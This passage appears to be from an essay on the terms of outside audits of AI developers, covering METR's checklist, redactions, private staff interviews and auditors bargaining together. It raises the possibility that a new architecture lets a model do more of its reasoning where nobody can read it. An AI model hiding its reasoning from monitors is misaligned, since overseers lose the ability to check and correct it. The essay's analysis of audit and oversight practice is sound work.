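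Architecture is the hardest case because the same fact can be among a company's most valuable secrets and among the most important things to know about the safety of its models. Anthropic's agreement keeps architecture from METR, and a competitor could profit from knowing it. But a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it, which is what The Information's story was about.

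METR's 2025 checklist asked Anthropic to confirm that the model didn't perform an especially large amount of computation between the pieces of text it produced. Anthropic could answer this without handing over the design. METR would have been relying on the company's word, but it could have checked the answer with engineers who hadn't seen it, if Anthropic had let it speak to them in private. Such an attestation is much weaker if the company also chooses which engineers the auditor may meet.

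The risk of leaks can justify close control over access and some redactions. It is a much weaker reason to stop an auditor from telling readers that something was redacted. Describing a redaction could occasionally reveal a secret, for example if the auditor wrote that it had removed a passage about an unannounced architecture. The auditor could instead write that it had removed evidence relevant to whether people can monitor the model. A rival would learn very little from that, but a customer or regulator would know what to ask next.

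Auditors might get better terms by bargaining together. On October 14, the day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about redactions. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter of minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. But they signed as individuals, and the White House accord that calls for outside evaluation does not specify how it should work. If one auditor refuses to accept secret redactions or to leave without saying why, Larkfield can look for another that will accept those terms.
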